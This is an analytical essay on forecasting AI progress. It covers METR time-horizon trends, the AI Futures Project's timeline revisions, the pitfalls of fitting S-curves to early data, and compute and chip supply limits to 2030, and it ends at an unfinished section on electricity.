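Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that, for AI, a task that takes a person 30 minutes is hardly more difficult than one that takes 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with length. An AI therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models moved through the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 in 2023 and early 2025, which may explain some of the fast growth in trends measured from 2024. It can't explain the growth since early 2025, which was on tasks longer than 30 minutes.

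### From 16 hours to a month of work

Suppose a model has a time horizon of 16 hours, and a forecaster wants to know when one will reach 167 hours, a working month. That is a 10.4-fold increase, or 3.4 doublings, which would take about 14 months at four months per doubling and about 24 months at seven. Both doubling times come from defensible data windows, so the choice of window moves the date by ten months.

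The starting point is also uncertain. Claude Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours in May 2026, the level above which METR calls results on that month's task suite unreliable. Measurements are noisy even at that level, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. If the true value was 8 hours, the trend reaches a working month one doubling time later.

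The assumption that the doubling time stays fixed is a much bigger problem than either of these. The table below starts from 16 hours, with a first doubling of about four months, and shows what happens if the pace then changes steadily.

| Each doubling takes | Working month (167 hours) | Working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 12 months | 21 months |
| The same time | 14 months | 28 months |
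| 20% more time than the last | 17 months | 51 months |

For tasks that take a working month, the three assumptions give dates only five months apart. For tasks that take a working year, the dates are two and a half years apart, and the gap keeps widening for longer tasks. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the time horizon becomes infinite after about 40 months. That can't be literally true, but it is roughly what some forecasters mean when they say that AI will soon handle tasks of any length. If each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, growth slows but never stops. Growth also slows under an S-curve fitted to the same data, but the time horizon eventually reaches a ceiling.

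Extrapolation is reasonably robust for a milestone three doublings away and poor for one ten doublings away. A forecaster who uses this chart to date the arrival of dangerous AI must decide how many doublings away it is, which METR's data don't show. The milestone may also require a success rate above 50%. If it requires 80%, and an AI's 80% time horizon is a fifth of its 50% one, the date is 2.3 doublings later, or nine months at the four-month pace.

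### What the tasks leave out

METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". One reason is the amount of skilled work needed to time people on long tasks. METR typically has about four people attempt each task, so a single month-long task would take some 670 hours. Even in the earlier suite, METR had no usable human timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

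The update added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. That rate is consistent with the older data. Going from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 to a 40-hour week in September takes 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one about every four months, although the two figures come from different task suites. If the week-long figure is right, two more doublings would bring the time horizon to a working month.

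METR also added tasks that call for judgment, and the models did badly on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much of developers' recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and a program checks the answers. This works well for code and mathematics, but less well when success is hard to define or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

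The extrapolated date is therefore a date for month-long tasks that a program can check. This matters for existential risk because a system that could overpower humanity would presumably need strategic judgment and the ability to act against resistance. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences from real work that METR acknowledges: the tasks involve no other agents, few of them punish mistakes, and few require careful use of a limited resource. Witkin also thinks METR timed too few people and chose them from too narrow a group.

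Some of these criticisms affect the date less than they appear to. If a typical expert would need only half the time METR's testers took, every time horizon halves. The trend line moves down but keeps its slope, so each milestone arrives one doubling time later. A constant ratio between time horizons on tests and on real work would also delay every milestone by a fixed amount. In Naam's comparison, the time horizons at 80% success that he extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google. If the ratio stayed at 33, which is about five doublings, each milestone would arrive about 20 months later, assuming time horizons double every four months. If the gap is growing, as Naam argues, time horizons on real work are doubling more slowly, and the delay gets longer with each milestone.

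According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the length of task they could complete about 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months.

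If typical task lengths are three and six hours, METR's formula converts those four percentages into a 50% time horizon of about 55 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October, or one doubling every five months. But the 80% time horizon hardly moved, from about 13 minutes to 17. These estimates are imprecise because they rest on four rounded percentages, and the mix of tasks may have changed between March and October. Still, they suggest how both sides can be right, because agents are succeeding more often at long tasks while remaining nearly as unreliable as before on short ones. A person who needs an agent to work unsupervised will see far less progress than METR's main chart shows.

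### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent in 2027. The group's model, unlike a straight line on METR's chart, includes feedback. Its central quantity is effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. As effective compute grows, AI gets better at writing code and at choosing which experiments to run ("research taste"). This speeds up the search for better algorithms, which makes effective compute grow faster still. The forecasters enter ranges for the uncertain numbers and simulate many possible futures, which gives a spread of dates.

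The first milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. To estimate how much effective compute this takes, the group originally chose a time horizon an Automated Coder would need. It then revised its forecasts several times.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
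| Around the end of 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 |

All the dates are medians except those in the last row, where the milestone is also more demanding. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The November change is therefore larger than it looks.

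AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives four reasons for the April revision. The group switched to METR's new task suite, added newly tested models, and shortened its estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon that he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That lower requirement removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new doubling time, so it accounts for perhaps a third of his eighteen-month shift.

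By August the group had lost some confidence in this approach. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it's unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They also say that forecasters disagree strongly about whether the doublings will speed up, which leads to vastly different dates. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially.

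Kokotajlo's central estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, from August 2026 to May 2028. Raising the target from 20 to 32, the value in the full model, adds less than four months. The date is much more sensitive to the present uplift. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thinks this result is biased downwards because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to May 2029, and starting from 1.04 moves it to spring 2030. Keeping the present uplift at 2 but doubling the doubling time to ten months also gives early 2030.

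The rate comes largely from what employees say. In surveys at Anthropic, reported coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The authors correct for an unusually strong model and get a doubling time of about 3.5 months, though Kokotajlo uses five months out of deference to colleagues. They admit that employees probably exaggerate, but argue that this doesn't affect the growth rate unless the exaggeration is increasing. That's a fair point, but it's less reassuring in a year when excitement about AI coding has grown so fast, because the exaggeration may have grown with it.

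Like Scott Alexander's dates, these forecasts leave room for a long delay. In August, Lifland still gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive after October 2070. Brendan Halstead gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after January 2050, and Kokotajlo gave the same chance for after April 2030. All three assumed that developers would go as fast as technically possible.

### What moved the November forecast

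The biggest influence on the November revision was METR's finding that research at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4%.

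They responded by keeping only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in these futures was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later, because growth between the two points was slower than in most of the futures they had kept. They also tried several simpler extrapolations. Extending the recent trend in research taste gives July or September 2027, extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

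Filtering a model in this way is legitimate if the model is right. But the model gave this acceleration less than a 4% chance, so seeing it is also evidence that the model is wrong. Suppose someone was 80% confident in the model, and thought the acceleration had a 30% chance of happening if the model was wrong. After METR's report, they should put the chance that the model is wrong at about 65%. The forecasters more or less accept this. They looked for explanations of the failure and reached no strong conclusions. Their best defence is that the simpler methods also give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, though most of those methods use data from the same company over the same few months.

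The speed-up is also uncertain. If it is 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, and 80% of the acceleration is due to AI, then AI's contribution is about 1.2. This is the same as the figure for May, so there would be no recent jump to extrapolate.

Earlier extrapolations have predicted both faster and slower progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's progression from full coding automation to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place during 2027. Before counting help from AI, they expected it to take even longer, because they thought growth in training compute and research staff would slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated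 it*, reports that his March 2025 "continuation of trend" projections to the end of 2026 proved too slow.

Mowshowitz thinks the November revision goes in the right direction but too far. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. His reason, which the doubling tables illustrate, is that a small change in how fast an exponential accelerates can move the date a great deal.

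A deeper objection concerns the step from automated AI research to AI that outperforms experts at everything. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that the AI Futures model treats this step as one more research milestone. Sceptics have long disputed this step because they think AI will need data from other fields, which faster AI research can't produce by itself. METR measured only the speed of AI research, so its report gives these sceptics no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic's acceleration owes a good deal to more compute for experiments. If so, AI contributed less than the November forecast assumes, and the feedback that drives the model's fastest scenarios is weaker.

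## Fitting an S-curve before the bend

All of these forecasts extend an exponential or a faster-growing curve. A sceptic can instead fit an S-curve to the same data and read off a ceiling and a date for the inflection point. Three researchers did this with METR's time horizons in February 2026 and found that the inflection point had passed eight months earlier. How seriously to take such a date depends on how much we can learn about an S-curve from its early data.

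### The logistic equation

The formula for the logistic curve is

N = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

N is the quantity that grows, for example the time horizon, and t is time. K is the ceiling, and t₀ is the date of the inflection point, when N is half of K. The growth rate r sets how fast N grows at the beginning, when the ceiling makes hardly any difference: N doubles every 0.69/r years. (The constant e is about 2.718.)

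On this curve, N grows at a rate of rN(1 − N/K) per year. The term in brackets is the share of the ceiling, K, that remains, and it slows growth as N approaches K.

Well before t₀, the term with e in it is so large that the 1 in front of it hardly matters. Without the 1, the formula becomes Ke^(r(t − t₀)), which is the exponential that matches the early part of the curve. Dividing the logistic by this exponential gives exactly 1 − N/K. So the logistic is below its matching exponential by the fraction N/K, for example by 5% at 5% of the ceiling. The growth rate falls by the same fraction, so the doubling time gets longer. For a quantity that starts out doubling every four months, the figures are:

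| Share of the ceiling reached | Gap below the exponential | Current doubling time | Time until the inflection point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4.0 months | 27 months |
| 5% | 5% | 4.2 months | 17 months |
| 10% | 10% | 4.4 months | 13 months |
| 25% | 25% | 5.3 months | 6 months |
| 50% | 50% | 8.0 months | none |

A forecaster is unlikely to notice a gap of 5% or 10% in METR's data, because the confidence intervals on recent models are far wider than that. At 10% of the ceiling, the inflection point is only about a year away, but the doubling time is just two weeks or so longer than it was at the start. METR's change of tasks alone moved its estimate of the doubling time by more than that.

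Early data determine the growth rate and current height of the exponential reasonably well, but they barely constrain the ceiling K or the inflection point t₀, because a higher ceiling with a later inflection point gives nearly the same early curve. A ceiling ten times higher delays the inflection point by only about 3.3 doubling times, since ten is about 2 to the power of 3.3.

If a 16-hour time horizon is doubling every four months, the inflection point is 13 months away with a ceiling of 160 hours, 27 months away with a ceiling of 1,600 hours, and 40 months away with a ceiling of 16,000 hours, or eight working years. This is a good argument for the sceptic, since even someone who allows for a thousandfold improvement has to expect the inflection point in under three and a half years. The forecaster can answer that the time horizon would by then be four working years.

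The date of the bend also depends heavily on the doubling time. If the doubling time is five months instead of four, the bend at 8,000 hours comes ten months later, the same delay that a ceiling almost six times higher would cause. METR's analyses give doubling times from about three to seven months, which would put this bend two and a half to six years away.

### What a fit can recover

*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994) reports on some 35,000 logistic fits that Modis and Alain Debecker ran on simulated data. They found that if the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be off by less than 20%, with 90% confidence.

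That would be good enough for most purposes, but METR's data don't meet the conditions. The errors on recent models are much larger than 10%, and nobody can tell whether the data cover half the curve without knowing the ceiling, which is what the fit is supposed to find.

The fitted ceiling doesn't help with this, because it tends to be too low. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, warns that every fitting program makes the curve flatten as early and as low as the constraints allow. He had by then fitted two or three logistic curves a day for 22 years. To compensate, he fits the same data several times with different weights and keeps the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. Modis uses S-curves to argue against the singularity, so he has no motive to exaggerate this weakness.

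*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates the bias in a simulated epidemic, refitting a logistic curve as new cases came in. The fitted inflection point stayed close to the date of each forecast until the real inflection point arrived. Early fits also tend to put the ceiling at about twice the current level. A fitted curve will therefore often look half complete when it isn't, and a forecaster who relies on Modis's rule will wrongly think that the data satisfy it.

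They also tried to recover a known ceiling of 1 from five noisy points, the last of them at 27% of the ceiling. The average estimate was 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the correct growth rate. These averages over 500 repetitions make the method look more accurate than it is, because a single attempt is far less certain. The researchers also assumed in advance that the ceiling was between 0 and 2, with every value equally likely, so guessing the midpoint without any data would have given exactly the right answer.

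*Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion about simulated population growth. Observations from the early and middle parts of a logistic curve are enough to estimate the growth rate and starting population, but they leave an extremely wide range of possible ceilings.

All these tests assume that growth is logistic, and the problem gets worse if it isn't. The brake in the logistic equation acts slightly from the beginning, so perfectly accurate early data would in principle reveal the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues describe another family of S-curves, which are purely exponential until they are halfway to the ceiling. Even infinitely many perfect measurements from the exponential part would fit every ceiling more than twice as high as the last measurement equally well.

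They also simulated an epidemic in a population split into two groups, with 10% of the people in one and 90% in the other. Two versions, with different levels of immunity and different incubation periods, produced the same case counts for 18 days and then diverged sharply. AI progress might be similar. Most of METR's tasks have answers that a program can check, and fast progress on those may not help predict where progress on tasks that need judgment will stop.

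Forecasters made this kind of mistake during the Covid pandemic. A peer-reviewed paper of July 2020 used a logistic model to predict a peak in late October and a total of 14.12 million infections worldwide. Sandberg and colleagues point out that the actual number was already at least ten times higher by September 2021, partly because new waves followed, which a single S-curve cannot represent. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, asked whether anyone can forecast the turning point precisely while an epidemic is still spreading, and answered "No, they can't." They found that predictions are reliable for a short time, but then the range of possible paths widens extremely fast.

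Data that can't locate a ceiling can't rule one out either, so none of this favours the exponential. Sandberg and colleagues recommend looking for information about the process from outside the curve, such as how many people a disease could infect. For AI, the nearest equivalent is probably an estimate of how much computing power, electricity and training data developers can get.

### A bend dated to June 2025

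Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, made the most direct attempt to find a bend in METR's data. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that METR counted as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They chose the ceiling, growth rate and inflection point that minimised the average squared gap between the curve and the time horizons. The fitted inflection point was 6 June 2025.

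METR had tried an S-curve and found an inflection point far in the future, which it took as a reason to dismiss a near-term plateau. Ge and colleagues rightly object that METR compared its exponential in detail with only two alternatives, a straight line and a curve that grows even faster. METR's exponential explains 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, but the early part of a logistic curve could fit about as well.

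They also wanted to explain why growth would look exponential and then stop. Their explanation is that two technologies improved one after the other. The first is the base language model, which got better as developers used more data and made models larger. The second is reasoning, meaning that developers train a model to work through a problem in written steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first such model, o1-preview, in September 2024. In simplified form, the equation is

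time horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

where base and reasoning each follow an S-curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much they contribute. For a model without reasoning, the bracket is just 1. The two abilities multiply because reasoning is of little use to a weak model and greatly improves a strong one. When the researchers fitted this equation, base ability had its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning on 6 June 2026. The projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

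They tried the same equation with exponentials in place of the two S-curves, and with splines, curves that can take almost any smooth shape. The table shows how well each version matched the 15 time horizons. The last column is the square root of the error, assuming they measured time horizons in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
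| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both splines | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The researchers warn against reading this as a clear win for S-curves. They measured every error on the same 15 models they had used for fitting. That favours curves with more adjustable numbers, and a logistic curve has one more than an exponential. *The modellers' encounter with ecological theory* (2013) describes the exponential as a logistic curve whose ceiling is arbitrarily high. So if both are fitted to the same data in the same way, the best logistic curve can never fit that data worse than the best exponential, even if there is no ceiling.

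But the curves in the table were fitted in different ways. Ge and colleagues fitted the single S-curve to minutes, METR fitted its exponential to logarithms, and the versions with base and reasoning come from the pass rates on individual tasks. Scoring them all in minutes favors the single S-curve. The equation with two exponentials, in the bottom row, has more than eight times the error of METR's exponential. Yet it can match that exponential almost perfectly if the contribution from reasoning is small, so the difference in error has little to do with whether AI progress is exponential.

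### Why the date came out so early

The choice between minutes and logarithms also explains much of the June 2025 date. Suppose a curve misses a model with a three-hour time horizon by 10%, or 18 minutes. The squared error is 324. If the same curve puts GPT-4 at 8 minutes instead of 4, an error of a factor of two, the squared error is only 16. The newest models therefore largely determine a fit in minutes. In logarithms, a miss by a factor of two counts equally for every model.

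Logarithms seem the better choice because METR's uncertainty grows roughly in proportion to the time horizon. It is hours for a model with a 12-hour horizon and minutes for one with a 4-minute horizon. Giving recent models more weight is still defensible, since they are more relevant to what happens next. But then the fit depends almost entirely on the time horizons from late 2024 to late 2025, and these few points lie close to a straight line when plotted in minutes. The middle of an S-curve looks like a straight line, so the fit puts its inflection point there. Sandberg and colleagues would expect this from a fit to early data, whether or not growth was about to slow.

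Another test is the doubling time, which lengthens steadily on a logistic curve and is twice its starting value by the inflection point. In Greenblatt's estimates for 2024 and 2025 it got shorter, and those estimates would have to be badly wrong for a slowdown this large to have gone unnoticed.

The single S-curve failed within months because newer models exceeded its ceiling. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed inflection point in June 2025 and has a time horizon of about three hours, so the fitted curve was probably no higher than that at the inflection point. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling there, which puts the ceiling at about six hours at most. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in the month the paper came out, though with a very wide confidence interval, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours three months later.

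Ge and colleagues called their view a competing hypothesis and never claimed that their S-curve was a forecast. They considered continued exponential growth plausible too, and wanted to show how fragile the existing forecasts were. The International Conference on Machine Learning later accepted a version of the paper as a position paper with a much firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract still says that it does not offer a rigorous forecast, so readers who know only the title will misunderstand what the researchers showed.

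Their general point doesn't depend on the June 2025 date. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss (2026) estimated the time horizons and the trend together in one model, rather than in two stages as METR does. He tried several shapes of growth and couldn't tell from the data which was right.

### Staggered S-curves

The version with base and reasoning is harder to dismiss because it put the bend in mid-2026, but it isn't well supported either. Only about half a dozen of the 15 models use reasoning, and the fit has to estimate three numbers from them: when reasoning takes off, how steeply, and how much it adds. The inflection point it gives for reasoning is more than six months after the newest model in the data, and logistic fits are least reliable when the inflection point lies beyond the data.

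It does predict that after June 2026, neither base ability nor the contribution from reasoning can double, so the time horizon can never quadruple. A generous starting point, the 16 hours of May 2026, gives a ceiling of 64 hours, or about a week and a half of full-time work. If reports that models can already do week-long tasks are right, the ceiling is less than one doubling away. A time horizon of two working weeks would refute this version unless another technology had arrived in the meantime.

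Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about the product of several S-curves, assuming the curves are equally steep and their inflection points are evenly spaced. The product grows exponentially before the first inflection point, keeps growing but more and more slowly between the first and the last, and then levels off. They describe the growth up to the last inflection point as exponential with a shrinking base.

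Each curve contributes equally to the growth rate until it bends. With three curves, each bend lowers the growth rate by about a third of its original value, so a doubling time of 4 months becomes 6 months, then 12, and then growth stops. On a logarithmic chart, the line would visibly flatten long before growth stopped, giving anyone tracking the doubling time plenty of warning. METR's doubling times have instead become shorter since 2024.

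But the equation the researchers fitted to the data differs from the one in their theorem. In the theorem, every technology adds to growth from the start. In the fitted equation, reasoning adds nothing until it arrives, because of the 1 in the bracket. Suppose three technologies arrive one after another, and each raises the time horizon tenfold over two years and then stops helping. The time horizon grows a thousandfold in six years, or about one doubling every seven months, which matches METR's original trend. The chart looks roughly straight for all six years, and then growth stops with almost no warning.

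This is the best version of the S-curve objection to METR's chart. It explains why growth has looked exponential for so long, and it doesn't require a slowdown, which the data don't show. According to Ge and colleagues, METR's forecast amounts to a prediction that breakthroughs like reasoning will keep coming, and we can judge whether they will only from knowledge of the field.

When Modis showed marketers his S-curve forecasts, they would ask what would happen if a competitor launched a powerful new product. He asked how often competitors had done so during the years covered by the data. They always answered "many times", so he told them that the forecast already allowed for it. By the same reasoning, if AI developers have found several large improvements since 2019, a forecaster who extends the trend already assumes more of them at about the same rate. That assumption could fail. But someone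 who expects a plateau has to assume that the breakthroughs stop, and the curve provides no evidence of that.

### Doublings of unequal size

The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes shows that equal multiples of task length aren't comparable steps, though everyone who fits a straight line or a curve to METR's chart assumes they are.

Nguyen and Fithian used item-response theory, the statistical method behind many standardised tests. It estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from who answered what correctly. They treated 26 AIs as the students and METR's tasks as the questions, and estimated how difficulty depends on the time a person needs. To test the fitted relationship, they repeatedly fitted it to some groups of tasks and predicted success on the others. It did better than METR's assumption of a steady relationship on all twelve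 measures they tried. The improvement came mostly from AIs with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for some of these the corrected time horizon is outside METR's 95% confidence interval.

On METR's chart, time horizons of 4 and 15 minutes are almost two doublings apart, which looks like about a year of progress at the original rate, but the difference in ability is slight.

Their results also support METR's trend, though. Nguyen and Fithian plotted the AIs' estimated abilities without converting them into hours. After rescaling, these abilities match METR's published time horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the researchers' own corrected time horizons do. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR may have been unintentionally measuring ability. So the flat stretch hasn't created the steady trend, and a forecaster can treat METR's chart as a fairly good record of ability with misleading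 labels on the vertical axis.

This undermines the search for an inflection point in hours. An exponential in hours is a straight line in ability, which has no inflection point. A logistic curve in hours has an inflection point, but it disappears on a logarithmic scale, where the curve bends downwards throughout. Whether AI has "passed its inflection point" therefore depends partly on the units. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* avoids this problem by taking the logarithm of METR's time horizons before looking for a change of pace.

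METR's earlier tasks went up to about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relationship between length and difficulty should stay the same beyond that. Suppose that ability keeps rising at a steady pace that doubles the time horizon every four months on the present tasks. If tasks of 40 to 160 hours turn out to be about equally difficult for AI, the time horizon will jump from one working week to four with hardly any improvement in the AI. If each doubling of length instead starts to add twice as much difficulty, the time horizon will take eight months to double. A logistic curve that started with a four-month doubling time would also take eight months to double at its inflection point, so growth would appear to be halfway to a ceiling even though ability hadn't slowed. Anyone who sees a bend in the time horizon should therefore check whether the estimated abilities bend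 too.

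## Limits on chips, electricity, money and training data

The specific version of the S-curve objection depends on whether there will be enough chips, electricity, money and data for the trend to continue. Epoch AI published the most thorough comparison of supply and need in 2024, and enough time has passed to check part of it.

### Could growth last until 2030?

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* asked whether the compute used to train the largest models could keep growing about fourfold a year. On that trend, the largest training run of 2030 would take about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, ten thousand times as much as GPT-4. The researchers estimated the largest run that each constraint would allow on its own.

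| Constraint | What one developer could use by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Electricity across many sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | no fixed supply | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

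A gigawatt (GW) is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that the industry uses as a unit of computing power. A token is a word or part of a word. Latency is the time signals take to pass through the chips. It limits model size because a training run processes its data in batches, one after another, so a big enough model would take too long to train however many chips the developer bought.

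The study concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that electricity would limit growth first, followed by chips. It did not settle whether anyone would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars required. Its ranges are wide, but if training compute grows fourfold a year, a tenfold error in the estimate of a supply changes the date when that supply becomes limiting by only 20 months.

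Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Growth of about threefold a year from that level would reach the study's figure by the end of 2030. A follow-up report, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, found that growth in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy could all continue until then. It gave a change in investors' mood, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

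Developers have nearly used up one source of growth in training compute, which is running the chips for longer. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, longer runs account for about a third of the increase since 2020. Runs much longer than a year make little sense, because better chips and algorithms arrive in the meantime. GPT-4's training run reportedly took about 100 days. If runs get 1.4 times longer each year, they reach a full year within four years of GPT-4's, or about now. Once runs stop getting longer, training compute would grow about threefold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers added chips faster.

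### Chips

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that by January 2026 the world had AI chips with the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s. The computing power that manufacturers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between two generations of Nvidia chips.

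The 2024 study estimated that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need close to 20 million H100 equivalents, and that no developer was likely to get more than a fifth of the world's supply. The world would therefore need about 100 million for one developer to have enough. If the total grows 2.5-fold a year from 15 million, it will pass 100 million in early 2028.

This growth comes partly from better chips and partly from more of them. Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, has slowed, after many premature predictions of its end. But AI chips have kept improving. In the 2024 study, compute per dollar doubled about every two years, and compute per unit of energy rose 28% a year between 2010 and 2024. Some of this improvement comes from less precise arithmetic. An H100 does twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Engineers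 can halve the number of bits only three more times before reaching one.

If chips stopped improving in computing power per dollar but spending kept growing at its previous rate, compute would still grow about 1.8-fold a year. The end of Moore's law would therefore slow AI's growth but not stop it.

Physics also leaves room for more efficient chips. An H100 draws 700 watts for about 10^15 operations a second. By the estimate Cotra used, a brain does about the same amount of calculation on 20 watts, so the chip uses 35 times as much energy. If energy efficiency improves by 28% a year, closing that gap would take 14 years. Landauer's principle sets the least energy needed to erase one bit of information, and an H100 uses over 200 million times the room-temperature minimum on each operation. Silicon transistors will reach practical limits long before they get down to that minimum, but it's hard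 to say where.

For now, manufacturers struggle more with two later steps in production, obtaining high-bandwidth memory and packaging stacks of it with each processor. This memory supplies data quickly enough to keep the processor working. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of these chips, planned to more than double its packaging capacity during 2024, and memory makers had sold nearly all their output until 2026. Epoch AI expected the two bottlenecks to allow 30% to 100% more chips each year. Sustaining the present growth rate requires about 80% more each year, near the top of that range, so packaging and memory may already be slowing growth.

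Chip factories are the next obstacle. In 2024, Nvidia's H100s needed only about 5% of TSMC's capacity for chips of their generation. If the number of AI chips grows 80% a year while factory capacity grows 10% or so, AI chips will need all of that capacity by about 2030. AI companies can outbid phone makers for existing capacity, but once they have used it all they will need new factories, which take four to five years to build according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025). The 2024 study estimated that TSMC could expand its output of silicon by about 27% a year if it raised its investment by 50% a year. Combined with better chips, this would still let compute grow about 1.8-fold a year.

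The leading developers can also expand their compute faster than the world's supply grows for a few years, by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If their compute grows 3.5-fold a year and the world's grows 2.5-fold, they will have all of it by about 2029, and after that their compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply.

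### Electricity

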